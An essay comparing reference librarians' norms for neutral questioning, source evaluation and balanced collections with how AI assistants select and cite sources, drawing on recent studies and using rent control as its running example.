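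This matters for source selection because the user's checking is one of the few safeguards against a slanted list. Suppose an assistant asks the voter whether he wants studies from American cities, he says yes, and two of the four studies it cites are from Germany. He may be less likely to notice the mismatch than if the assistant had never asked. An assistant that asks a question should therefore show in its answer how it used the reply, for example by naming the city beside each study.

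### How wording changes the answer

The wording of a question can favour an answer before anyone has searched. Someone who asks how vitamin C cures colds, for instance, has presupposed that it does. This is called framing, and assistants are quite susceptible to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes tests in which models answered health questions using documents supplied by the researchers. The researchers worded each question in three ways, presupposing the right answer, the wrong answer, or neither. Models agreed with the established answer most often when the question presupposed it, less often when the wording was neutral, and least often when the question presupposed the opposite. The order was the same for every model and dataset. A misleading question often outweighed helpful documents.

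More recent models still have this problem. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that responses followed a slant strongly when the prompt told the model which side to take, and much more weakly when it only hinted at the user's view. Giving the models more room to reason made no real difference. The weaker effect is arguably more troubling, because a user who lets his opinion show without asking the assistant to argue for it may take its agreement as confirmation.

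These experiments measured what the models concluded. It is less well established that wording also changes which sources an assistant cites, but it very likely does, since the assistant builds its search queries from the user's question. A request for evidence that rent control fails will probably lead to searches containing words like "failure" or "shortage". A good test would have to separate the effect of wording from other causes. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of five search systems on 11,000 real queries, found that the same query produced very different sets of sources in different systems. Results also vary between runs of the same system, as Chen and Koudas saw with ChatGPT. An experimenter would therefore need to use one system, repeat each wording many times, and check whether the source lists differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

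*Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), a post on the blog of ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, gives an example of framing, though Stroshane is partly misled by framing too. Stroshane objects to officials who use AI to flag books for removal from school libraries. The lieutenant governor of Texas had threatened to cut funding to any school district that held any of 2,266 books on a mostly AI-generated list. Stroshane argues that a chatbot's response follows the values built into the prompt, so a district that asks about a book using an activist group's rating scale will get the group's opinion back. The research above supports this argument.

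Stroshane then tried the reverse, asking ChatGPT to "summarize the educational merits" of books on the list, such as Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, and ChatGPT did so. Stroshane describes this prompt as resting on "an objective legal standard" and concludes that the responses demonstrate the books' educational value. But asking for a book's merits presupposes that it has some, just as asking for its vulgar passages presupposes that it contains them. ChatGPT could probably find educational merits in almost any book. To learn anything about these books, Stroshane would have needed a question that could be answered either way, such as whether a given book has educational value and what the evidence is. Trying the same prompt on books that nobody would put in a school library would also have helped.

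The blog post does show the effect of framing, since the same kind of system supplied a case for removing the books and a case for keeping them, depending on who was asking. Stroshane also proposes a safeguard that limits the damage from the flattering prompt. If a chatbot says a book has no educational value, the district should not remove it on that basis alone, but should send it to a committee of trained staff who have the full text. Under that rule, a biased prompt can help keep a book on the shelf but can't get one removed. That may be sensible for a school library, where a wrongly removed book is lost to every student, but it doesn't protect someone asking about rent control, who can be misled in either direction.

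### Answering a request for "evidence that rent control fails"

Suppose a user types "evidence that rent control fails" into an assistant. The user may be a voter who has heard that it fails and wants to know more, a student who has to argue that side in a debate, or a landlord writing to the city council. The assistant could answer the request as written, ask a clarifying question first, or answer it and mention what it is leaving out.

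The assistant can simply serve the request as put, citing only studies in which rent control reduced the supply of housing or discouraged building. This follows Wilson's rule, and nobody could say that the assistant had judged the user. The student gets exactly what he needs, but the voter doesn't, because whether a policy fails depends on what it was for. Rent control usually does hold down the rents it covers, as most of the studies in Kholodilin's count found, and nothing in the answer would tell the voter that those studies exist. One of the librarians Taylor interviewed said that when chemists and engineers got conflicting figures, some would take "the number that fits their number best", but they had at least seen the other figures.

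The assistant could instead ask a question first. "Are you sure you don't want both sides?" would fail RUSA's test because it implies that he should. "How are you planning to use this information?" is neutral and would distinguish the student from the voter. But the assistant would also have to ask it even-handedly. If it questions people who want evidence that rent control fails but promptly serves those who want evidence that it works, it is treating one opinion as suspect, and no single user could tell. A developer could check for this by sending both requests a few hundred times and counting how often the assistant asks the question in each case. Even a fair question adds a turn to the conversation, and the student, who knew what he wanted, may well find it irritating.

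In the third approach, the assistant gives the user what he asked for and adds a sentence or two about the list. It might say that these studies concern supply and construction, and that it has left out studies of rents in controlled homes, most of which found that those rents fell. This passes RUSA's test because it describes the list without commenting on the person who asked for it. The student can ignore the note, and the landlord learns what the other side will say to the council. The note should give a specific finding, which the voter can look up. A reminder that "it is important to consider multiple perspectives" gives him no information and sounds like a reproach. A user who asks for evidence that rent control works should get a similar note about supply.

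The third approach is the best default because it helps the voter even if the assistant doesn't know he is one. This is a judgment based on the librarians' norms, not an experimental result. Asking first makes more sense when the possible purposes call for quite different sources, or when the assistant is about to spend a long time on a report that would be tedious to redo. If the user has already said he is preparing for a debate, the assistant can answer the request as stated.

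An assistant still doesn't have to go along with a false premise. If someone asks a librarian for proof that rent control has never lowered anyone's rent, she can't supply it and would have to tell him that most of the studies found the opposite. She is judging the claim, not him, and can use the same tone she would use to tell him that a book is out on loan.

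## Judging which sources are good enough to use

Once the librarian knows what the voter wants to find out, she searches and gets far more results than he can read, so she has to decide which are good enough to give him. Librarians usually look at five things: authority (who wrote the source and what they know about the subject), accuracy (whether other evidence supports it), currency (whether it is recent enough for the question), purpose (whether the author wants to inform, persuade or sell) and coverage (how much of the question it addresses). A source may do well on only some of these. A careful study of one city's rent law in the 1990s may be strong on authority and accuracy, but its coverage is poor if the voter's measure exempts new buildings and the old law didn't.

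### The RUSA business guidelines

RUSA has turned these criteria into rules for questions about business, where a bad source can cost someone money. The current version of the American Library Association's *Guidelines for Business Information Responses* dates from 2022. Four of its rules would suit rent control just as well:

- Staff should offer another source for comparison whenever possible, so that the user can assess accuracy.
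- They should stress publication dates when the information is time-sensitive.
- They should tell the user when more current information may exist elsewhere.
- They should help the user tell information from advertising where the two are easy to confuse.

Fortune's 2025 article relied on a 2012 poll of economists, which shows why dates matter. A librarian following these rules would point out the poll's age and mention the newer one from 2024. The advertising rule would apply to a property management company's "guide to rent control" that ends with a contact form. The company's summary of the local law may be correct, but the voter should know that the company is looking for customers.

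Under these rules, the librarian rarely has to reject a source. She usually adds something to it, such as a date, a second source or a warning. An AI assistant could do the same in a few words, and the voter would then be better prepared if he came across the Fortune article elsewhere.

### Lateral reading and authority in context

Lateral reading means leaving a page to check what others say about its source. It works better than studying the page alone, which shows only what its publisher chose to put there. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, described the practice after watching historians, students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once and reached sounder conclusions in less time. Many of the historians and students stayed on the site and gave too much credit to features like a professional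 design.

Suppose the librarian finds a well-footnoted report against rent control from a housing institute she has never heard of. She searches for the institute's name and learns that a landlords' association funds it. The figures may still be right, but she now knows to compare them with someone else's.

The Association of College and Research Libraries, ALA's division for academic libraries, teaches that authority is "constructed and contextual". It is constructed because different communities recognize different people as experts, and contextual because a source that is good enough for one purpose may not be for another. A tenant is an authority on what happened in her building when the landlord stopped making repairs, but not on how many flats developers built across the city. An economist who has studied construction may know nothing about her building.

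Models seem to have picked up a version of this principle. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between research papers with equivalent content and different journal names. They chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover all subjects.

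### Which sources assistants cite

The largest study of news citations, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), is now more than a year old. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from real users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet's political leaning by who shared its links on Twitter, using a panel of 1.5 million users matched to American voter records. If mostly Democrats shared an outlet's links, it counted as left-leaning. The outlets' quality scores combined several ratings by fact-checkers and researchers, and covered about four-fifths of the news citations.

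| Provider | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Nearly all the remaining citations went to centrist outlets. OpenAI's models also relied heavily on a few outlets, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8% of their news citations. When users chose between two answers, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected their choice, so developers who train models on user ratings will face little pressure to improve either.

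A newer evaluation, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), looks at types of source. It tested four models in May 2026 with 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Experts had sorted sources into six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal), and a formula turned these types into a score from 0 to 100 that also accounted for whether a state controlled the outlet. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.8, GPT-5.5 74.3 and Grok 4.3 73.7.

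Better sources did not come with more accurate answers. Only 59% of Claude's answers were free of false claims, against 91% of GPT-5.5's. Claude's answers contained more checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims was also false. These accuracy figures are rough because the experts often disagreed about whether a claim was true. A college librarian would also notice that the source score does not yet take off points for sources outside their area of competence, so a medical journal's editorial on rent control would score as well as an economics paper.

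For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues put 11,500 queries in December 2025 to Google Search, to the AI Overviews that Google places above its results, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model that Google has since followed with newer ones. The three drew on very different pages. For any two of them, only 11% to 18% of the pages that either one returned appeared in both lists.

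The researchers also tested queries where a bad source could do public harm, asking what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Google produced an AI Overview for 94% of these queries. AI Overviews and Gemini both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did, and Gemini drew more on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model. By one organization's ratings, 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so the small gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews means little, though Gemini's larger gap is harder to dismiss.

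On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to limit global warming, a third of the AI Overviews and 5.6% of Gemini's answers opened by taking a side. AI Overviews were rare for trending topics, but one gave a winner for a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account named a winner. A librarian who looked up the account would have quickly seen that it was satirical.

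Some of the pages that assistants cite are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected the pages that four services cited in answer to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Flagged pages made up 16.3% of all pages cited on health, 13.3% of those on the environment and 11.1% of those on politics.

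The true share may well be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, but missed about 31% of articles sampled from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. AI writing is not always bad, though. Some of the flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical papers, where a researcher may have used a model to tidy up the English. The greater worry is that two-thirds of the sites with flagged pages had only one, so an assistant can't solve the problem by blocking a short list of sites.

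### What a skew in cited outlets proves

The skew in Yang's table doesn't prove that the models are biased, because it could have at least four causes. The web may hold more pages of one kind, or search engines may rank them higher. Publishers may have blocked the assistant from their sites. The ratings may be wrong for some outlets. Or the model may favour certain outlets by name. Yang acknowledges that the cause can't be determined from the data.

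Comparing AI search with ordinary search partly tests the first explanation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. On the same ratings, all eight leaned left on average, including Google and Bing, so a skew can appear without a language model choosing the sources. The comparison does not show whether Google and Bing lean left because of what is on the web, how they rank it, or how the raters scored it.

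Blocking clearly affects which sources are cited in some cases. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that regularly appeared in Google Search, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and ScienceDirect, a large platform for academic journals. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini. Someone who looked only at Gemini's citations might wrongly conclude that it rated Reuters as a poor source. Blocking may also lower the quality of the remaining sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research finding that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do.

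Blocked access could affect the voter too. If a journal's platform blocks an assistant, the assistant may miss a review of rent control studies but find a think tank's free summary of it. Kholodilin's work is available both as a journal review and as a think tank summary. An auditor who saw only the citation to the summary might conclude that the assistant preferred free-market think tanks to journals.

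The percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on how outlets are rated. The scores Yang used are based on which Americans share an outlet's links, so the Spanish newspaper *El País* and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning. Those scores reflect the outlets' American readers more than the outlets' own politics. The cut-off points also matter. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's search models tended to cite left-leaning sources when checking political claims. The source they cited most was the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which scored about −0.3 on the scale Yang used. Yang counted outlets as left-leaning only below −0.33, so PolitiFact would probably have been in the centre.

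Scores for a few large sites can also decide the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the rated sites that the engines returned. Its credibility rating was slightly below the midpoint, which lowered the score of every engine that used it often. Bing scored highest for credibility partly because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which had a good score.

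The skew can also run to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic system whose web search favoured news outlets with audiences further right than the population as a whole. Those outlets received 57% of the citations that the researchers could match to a national survey. This exploratory result comes from a small country and, again, is based on the politics of audiences, not articles, but it is evidence against the idea that AI search leans left everywhere.

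To find out whether a model favours certain outlets, researchers have to control its input. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events for which the website AllSides had collected one article each from the left, centre and right. They asked models to choose one of the three, sometimes with the outlets' names hidden and sometimes with the names swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, so the name alone influenced them. For example, they chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to be biased hardly helped. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, and the smallest showed little preference.

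Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found the same kind of effect in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and moved each one through every position in the list, so that neither quality nor order could explain the choice. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. The researchers also compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models that picked only one chose the worse result 68% of the time in the typical case, compared with 19% when both sites were neutral.

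When the researchers kept the text of academic papers the same and changed only the site shown, a favoured site raised the selection rate by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not test news. To show how such a preference could arise, they trained small models on choices between products from invented shops. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the model later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. A model could similarly learn that journals are usually right about rent control, and then cite a weak journal article over a better city report.

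The table shows which explanations each study can tell apart.

| Study | Supply and ranking of pages | Blocking | Ratings | Model's preference for a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly, by comparison with ordinary search | No | No | No |
| Grossman and colleagues | Partly, by comparison with ordinary search | Yes, for Gemini | No | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Held constant | Held constant | No | Yes |
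| Song and colleagues | Held constant when changing labels | Held constant when changing labels | Not used | Yes |

The studies suggest that model preferences are real but probably not the whole cause of the skew in news citations. Nobody has yet measured how much these preferences contribute to the skew in a live assistant. To do that, researchers would need to get a list of every page the assistant retrieved, cited or not, and rerun the last step with the outlets' names changed.

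Even a skew that came entirely from the model would not prove that the model chose badly. If the outlets rated highest for quality also tend to lean left, a system that selected only for quality would produce a left-leaning list. News outlets are also only a small part of what has to be judged. An answer about rent control could cite only centrist newspapers and still rely on landlords for every figure, because the newspapers all quoted the same landlords' association.

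### What makes a page persuasive to a model

In an early study in 2024, Alexander Wan and two colleagues at Berkeley gave models web pages with conflicting answers to a question. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are long out of date, and later experiments have produced more complicated results.

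*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that a description of research methods can be very persuasive to AI models. Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked them to estimate it. When one source simply asserted a figure that the others rejected, the models mostly ignored it. When the same source described a plausible method, the models' estimates moved most of the way towards its figure, and adding statistics moved them further.

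Impossible statistics, however, had about 74% of the added effect of valid ones. One source claimed a 95% confidence interval (the range that should contain the true value) only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400 people. A sample of that size would normally give a range of three or four points. The models could usually spot this error when they reviewed the claim alone, but they seldom questioned it when it appeared among other sources. Even when a model noted that the range looked suspicious, it often still gave the source significant weight.

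Telling the models to think critically had no real effect. Telling them exactly which statistical checks to run made some of them more sceptical, but those models also gave less weight to valid statistics. A separate program that recalculates the range might work better than another warning in the prompt. Technical jargon from the wrong field barely swayed the models, though.

The type of source and the number of times a claim appears also affect which claims models favour. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models with conflicting claims about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. This order is a sensible starting point, and close to what many librarians would use with no other information. But repeating a claim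 from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

Repetition is a poor guide on a contested question. If five local news sites print a landlord association's press release, they are one source, and an assistant could use lateral reading to trace all five back to the association. A model that counts them as five confirmations could overlook the city's own figures. Publishers who understand these habits can write pages to exploit them, and can easily fake a method section.

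Some features of a page may improve its chances of being selected before a model evaluates its argument. Zhang and colleagues found that pages from AI search were about four school grades easier to read, on a standard formula, than those from ordinary search, and came from less visited sites. A pamphlet in plain English may therefore have an advantage over a journal article, which helps the voter if the pamphlet is right.

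### Sorting six sources on rent control

Suppose the search has returned six kinds of source for the voter. Each can support some claims and not others, so the table sorts them by what a librarian or an assistant could reasonably cite them for, rather than ranking them from best to worst.

| Source | Good enough to support | Not enough on its own for |
|---|---|---|
| Study in an economics journal | What one law did in one place and period | What rent control does in general |
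| Review of studies | How findings vary across many laws and places | What this measure will do in this city |
| Landlord association report | The association's position and the costs its members report | The effect of the law on the supply of housing |
| Tenants' union pamphlet | The union's position and what its members report about repairs or evictions | How common those experiences are |
| City data | Registered rents, building permits and similar counts | Whether the law caused a change |
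| AI-written blog | Nothing about rent control, though its links may lead to something better | Any factual claim |

The review is the best place to start for a voter who wants to know how such laws have worked elsewhere. But if he asks why landlords oppose the measure, the association's report is a better source, because the association is the best authority on its own views. The city's permit figures are the best evidence that building fell after a law passed, but they can't show that the law caused the fall, since interest rates may have risen in the same year.

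Kholodilin's summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs falls between two rows because it reviews the research but was published by a free-market think tank. A librarian could give it to the voter because it is free and short, as long as she told him who published it and pointed him to the journal version for comparison. She should do the same with a summary from a tenants' group.

The AI-written blog is the weakest source because possibly nobody checked it, and the voter can't tell. An anonymous blog by a human would be little better. If the blog links to a study, the assistant should open the study and cite that. Otherwise, it should leave the blog out, however clear and well organized it is. An assistant can't rely on a detector to find such pages, given how many Pangram missed, so it should apply the same rule to any page with no named author or organization. A city's own web page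 is different, even if an official used AI to draft it, because the city is answerable for what it publishes.

An assistant should treat the landlord association and the tenants' union the same way. Both know things that economists don't, and both want to win the vote. If the assistant looks for a second source before repeating the union's figures, it should do so for the association's figures too. A developer can test this by swapping the names on the association's report and the union's pamphlet and checking whether the assistant still cites the same numbers.

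## The dispute over balanced collections

Even when a librarian judges sources well, most of what she can give the voter is there because somebody chose to acquire it. Since the 1950s, librarians have argued about what makes a collection on a divisive subject fair and when leaving a book out amounts to censorship.

### Selecting and censoring

The profession's standard answer is *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), an essay by Asheim, a librarian who taught at the University of Chicago. Asheim argues that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, so its strengths can outweigh minor objections, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. The selector judges the whole book by what is in it, whereas the censor picks out single words or passages and asks about the author's politics or private life.

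Suppose two libraries turn down the same book, which defends rent control. The first already owns two better ones, while the second expects the landlords on its board to complain. Both collections lack the book, but by Asheim's test the first library is selecting and the second is censoring, because he counted a rejection made from fear of trouble as censorship. The second librarian has judged the book by her own "devotion to three square meals a day".

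Asheim raised this objection himself. He answered that losing a leg to a surgeon who amputates to save your life is different from losing it to a sadistic surgeon, and that the victim knows the difference. The analogy fails on that last point, because a patient usually knows why the surgeon operated, but a reader who finds no defence of rent control can't tell whether the librarian left it out because it seemed weak or for fear of a complaint.

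Asheim's distinction is therefore most useful to people who can examine how the librarian decided, such as her director or the librarian herself. Even they may have trouble applying it. Asheim admitted that librarians can disguise their motives, and that their standards, such as the author's sincerity or the likely effect on readers, are vague enough for a censor to use. A few years later the sociologist Marjorie Fiske interviewed 204 school and public librarians and administrators in California. As Harmeyer recounts in *Potential Collection Development Bias* (1995), almost two-thirds of those who selected books said that controversy over a book or its author could keep them from buying it. Even among those who believed in the freedom to read, 40% sometimes took controversy into account, particularly if they could find a more respectable reason for avoiding the book.

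The rule is also less helpful when money is short. Asheim's selector tries to keep a book "if there is anything good" in it, but that is true of nearly every serious book on housing, and the library may be able to afford only five. The rule works well for deciding whether to keep a book someone has complained about, but to choose five books out of two hundred, the librarian needs some idea of what a balanced set would be.

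### ALA's text on diverse collections

The American Library Association adopted a policy on balanced collections in July 1982 and has amended it five times, most recently on May 29, 2025. The current version, *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, states that a balanced collection "doesn't need to include every viewpoint in equal amounts".

The idea that a balanced collection doesn't need equal numbers of books on each side goes back at least to 1970, when LeRoy Merritt, a library school dean, explained the practical reason for it. Libraries have to follow what publishers produce, and can't put off buying a book until one appears on the other side. The draft of ALA's *Diverse Collections* (2019) already ruled out any need for "a one-to-one equivalence for each viewpoint", and earlier versions defined balance as a diversity of materials rather than equal numbers.

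The *ALA Intellectual Freedom Committee Report to Council* (2025) prints the 2019 and 2025 texts together. Most of the changes only simplify the language, but some affect the meaning.

| Subject | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet needs | Buy what people ask for, and also fill gaps and meet needs nobody has expressed | Include materials that are popular, diverse or both |
| Staff opinions | Must not "unduly influence" decisions | Should not influence decisions |
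| Fear of complaints | Refusing a book because of potential controversy is censorship | The same, and fear of a challenge should not stop staff from adding diverse materials |

The first change matters most for balance. If nobody in a town of tenants ever asks for books arguing the landlords' side, the 2019 text gave the librarian a clear reason to buy them anyway. Under the 2025 text, she has to infer that reason from the call for different viewpoints. The last change brings the policy closer to Asheim's position.

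Both versions call for "equity in content and ideas", which means taking account of structural inequalities and of whether accurate, timely material is available. ALA's *Equity, Diversity, Inclusion, and Belonging* defines equity as considering differences to ensure a fair process and outcome, and mentions groups that have faced barriers to education and employment. This definition makes sense for people but is harder to apply to ideas, because those barriers affect the people who hold ideas, not the ideas themselves.

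Under the policy, libraries should consider self-published and local material, which supports a librarian who buys the union's pamphlets on rent control because tenants rarely publish. But a retired immigrant who rents out the flat downstairs rarely publishes either, and the policy leaves unclear whether librarians should also make an extra effort to include his view. It provides no baseline for judging balance, such as each view's share of published books, local opinion or expert support. It also has no guidance for pamphlets that add a missing view but contain incorrect figures.

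Ithaka S+R's *Leading by Diversifying Collections* (2022) found no agreed definition of building a diverse collection, and most libraries' strategic plans include no specific criteria for it. ALA's policy manual, *B.2 Intellectual Freedom*, still summarizes the policy without mentioning equity. In that summary, librarians should select content "on all subjects" to meet the needs of everyone they serve.

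### Neutrality and its critics

David Berninghausen's 1972 attack on activism within ALA is still the classic defence of neutrality. He had seen the right threaten the freedom to read during the McCarthy years, and by the late 1960s he saw a similar threat from the new left. According to Samek, he feared that if ALA took positions on matters such as war and race, it would end up deciding which books libraries could hold. He wanted librarians to choose from everything published rather than from an approved list. His argument is strong because it applies no matter who is in power, since a librarian who accepts a political test for books because she agrees with it has no good objection if her opponents later impose their own.

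In the replies that *Library Journal* published in 1973, Patricia Schuman, a librarian at Brooklyn College, asked where Berninghausen had been when libraries weren't buying the publications of movement groups. The activists had compiled a guide to such material, *Alternatives in Print*, and wanted to add the underground press to collections without removing anything. This was a good answer to the charge that they would narrow what people could read, because they were doing more to put "all points of view" on the shelves than a librarian who bought only from the usual catalogues.

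It was a weaker answer to Berninghausen's worry about ALA itself. Librarians can stock books in favour of a war that their association opposes, but readers who support the war may doubt that they will. Samek, who sympathizes with the activists, thinks Berninghausen prevailed mainly by making librarians afraid that ALA would lose its tax exemption. Berninghausen admitted that library issues were sometimes hard to separate from other ones.

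Neutrality can also turn into a refusal to think about consequences. In 1976, Robert Hauptman tested librarians with a request that should have troubled them, and none refused it on ethical grounds.

ALA held a debate on neutrality in Denver in 2018, and American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018) printed the main speeches. James LaRue, who directed ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, defended a narrow version of neutrality, under which librarians should not deny anyone service, meeting rooms or materials because of that person's beliefs. He would give a hate group's contact details to anyone who asked, because people would stop trusting a library that decided which groups deserved the label. LaRue's full remarks, *Are libraries neutral?* (2018), begin with a 1938 protest in Des Moines over Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The library's director responded by drafting the statement that became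 the Library Bill of Rights.

Chris Bourg, who ran the libraries at MIT, replied that keeping a disputed book takes a side. In a 2016 survey, 51% of Americans favoured removing from their public library a book by a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States, and 35% favoured removing one arguing that black people are inferior. Bourg is right, because a library must either have the book or not. LaRue can agree, because a library that keeps both books takes a side on whether libraries should remove books for their views, but not on the views themselves.

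Emily Drabinski, a librarian at Long Island University, made a stronger objection. A library that buys 45 copies of *Fire and Fury*, a bestseller about the Trump White House, can't also buy a run of books from Cave Canem, an organization for black poets. LaRue's rule forbids rejecting either because of its views, but it doesn't help the librarian choose between them. She will probably follow demand and reviews, which favour writers who already have an audience, even if nobody intends that. Emily Knox, who teaches librarianship in Illinois, concluded that a supposedly neutral choice is "almost always a choice for the status quo".

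Critics often add that libraries have never been neutral. Publishers Weekly's *Once More for Those in the Back* (2022) made this reply to Stanley Kurtz, a conservative commentator who wanted libraries to "recapture" their role as a neutral sphere. History supports the critics' claim, since many American libraries once excluded or segregated black readers. But those libraries failed to treat people neutrally, so their record is at least as good a reason to try harder to be neutral as it is to give up on neutrality.

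Em Claire Knowles, who spoke on LaRue's side, more or less recommended trying harder. She described neutrality as something librarians have to keep working at. In a version of her remarks printed in the newsletter BCALA (2018), she told them to look beyond the traditional selection tools and ask the public for recommendations. A librarian who did this would find some of the books Drabinski was worried about. Knowles and Drabinski probably disagreed less about buying books than the debate format suggested.

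They still differ on whether a library should have political aims. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2022) suggests a compromise in which libraries take clear positions on the broad principles in ALA's Code of Ethics and stay neutral on narrower political issues. That line would be hard to draw. An economist may consider rent control a narrow question about prices, while a tenant facing eviction considers it a matter of justice.

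ALA has moved towards the critics' position but kept the older language. In a resolution in early 2021, its council blamed the profession's "misplaced emphasis on neutrality" for encouraging white supremacy. Later that year it added a ninth principle to the Code, which commits librarians to advancing racial and social justice. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) calls ALA's message incoherent, because ALA also tells the public that libraries must provide "an impartial environment".

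### Pluralism as a defence of neutrality

Part of the trouble is that ALA never defined "neutrality". Dudley and Wright (2022) point out in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice* that the word appears in neither the Library Bill of Rights nor the Code of Ethics. The code of Canada's national library federation does use it, describing librarians as "strictly committed to neutrality", according to slides from Ex Libris (2025).

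Dudley and Wright, both Canadian librarians, split neutrality into four parts. A library can be neutral about values by not promoting a political or religious view, about stakeholders by welcoming everyone equally, about processes by applying the same open procedures to everyone, and about goals by leaving people to decide what to do with what they learn. This is more useful than asking whether libraries are neutral, because a library could welcome landlords and tenants equally and still fail on process if it bought whatever the tenants requested but sent the landlords' requests to a committee.

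Dudley (2023), in *Library Neutrality and Pluralism*, argues that neutrality matters only as a means to pluralism, a shared political life among people with different ideas of what is good. In his view, a public library should not impose any of these ideas on people who don't share it. Dudley accepts the critics' point that selection requires judgment and that all library work involves values, but he concludes that librarians should be more careful because they may be wrong. When one group expects a book to harm it, he argues, librarians should also weigh the harm to others if the book is missing.

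This answers Bourg well, because it defends neutrality as a value and doesn't claim to be value-free. It answers Drabinski less well, because Dudley's 30 principles call for the fullest and most diverse selection possible but don't help a librarian who can afford only one of two good books choose between them.

### Whether to stock known falsehoods

Plainly false books are a problem for all of these positions. The librarians John Swan and Noel Peattie debated this in *The Freedom to Lie* (1989). A few years earlier, the California Library Association had agreed to let a Holocaust denier exhibit at its conference, then backed out after protests. Swan argued that a librarian's job is to provide access, not to certify the truth, and that people can't understand or answer a lie they can't read. Peattie thought that librarians also have a duty to the truth and need not lend the library's reputation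 to liars.

Swan's case is strongest for research. A historian of antisemitism has to read denial tracts, and a student who has seen their claims online may want to compare a tract with a refutation. Dudley adds John Stuart Mill's argument that hearing an incorrect view makes people better at defending the correct one, though this works only if they also hear the correct one. Since ALA dropped its accuracy test in 1967, its policy has been closer to Swan's view than to Peattie's.

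Peattie's case is strongest when libraries are short of money. The legal critic Baldwin, in a comment quoted by Samek, could not see why a library with too few resources should accommodate "mushroom hunters or Holocaust deniers". Even Knowles, who was defending neutrality, thought in 2018 that libraries must exclude inaccurate material and fake news, but should explain and justify the exclusion if anyone challenges it.

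Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking what the reader wants the book for. A Holocaust denial tract is good evidence of what deniers claim but worthless as evidence of what happened in the war. A university library should own some, as it owns other propaganda. A town library with ten books on the Holocaust has no good reason to include a denial tract among them, because a reader may well mistake it for history. If a reader asks for one, the library can try to borrow a copy.

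### Counting the books on each side

Many librarians say they stock both sides of a dispute, and a few researchers have tested this claim. In late 1992 Harmeyer chose eight popular books on abortion and had ten judges, five from each side, place them on a scale from very pro-life to very pro-choice. The judges rated three books pro-life, four pro-choice and one neutral. Harmeyer then counted the libraries that held each book, using OCLC, a shared catalogue to which 460 California libraries belonged.

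| Type of library | Holdings of the three pro-life books | Holdings of the neutral book | Holdings of the four pro-choice books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 40 | 12 | 161 |
| Public | 86 | 2 | 242 |
| Religious-affiliated | 22 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 148 | 14 | 418 |

Harmeyer concluded that California libraries were three times as likely to collect pro-choice books as pro-life ones. Religiously affiliated libraries held only slightly more pro-life books, so he inferred that they did a better job of offering different views.

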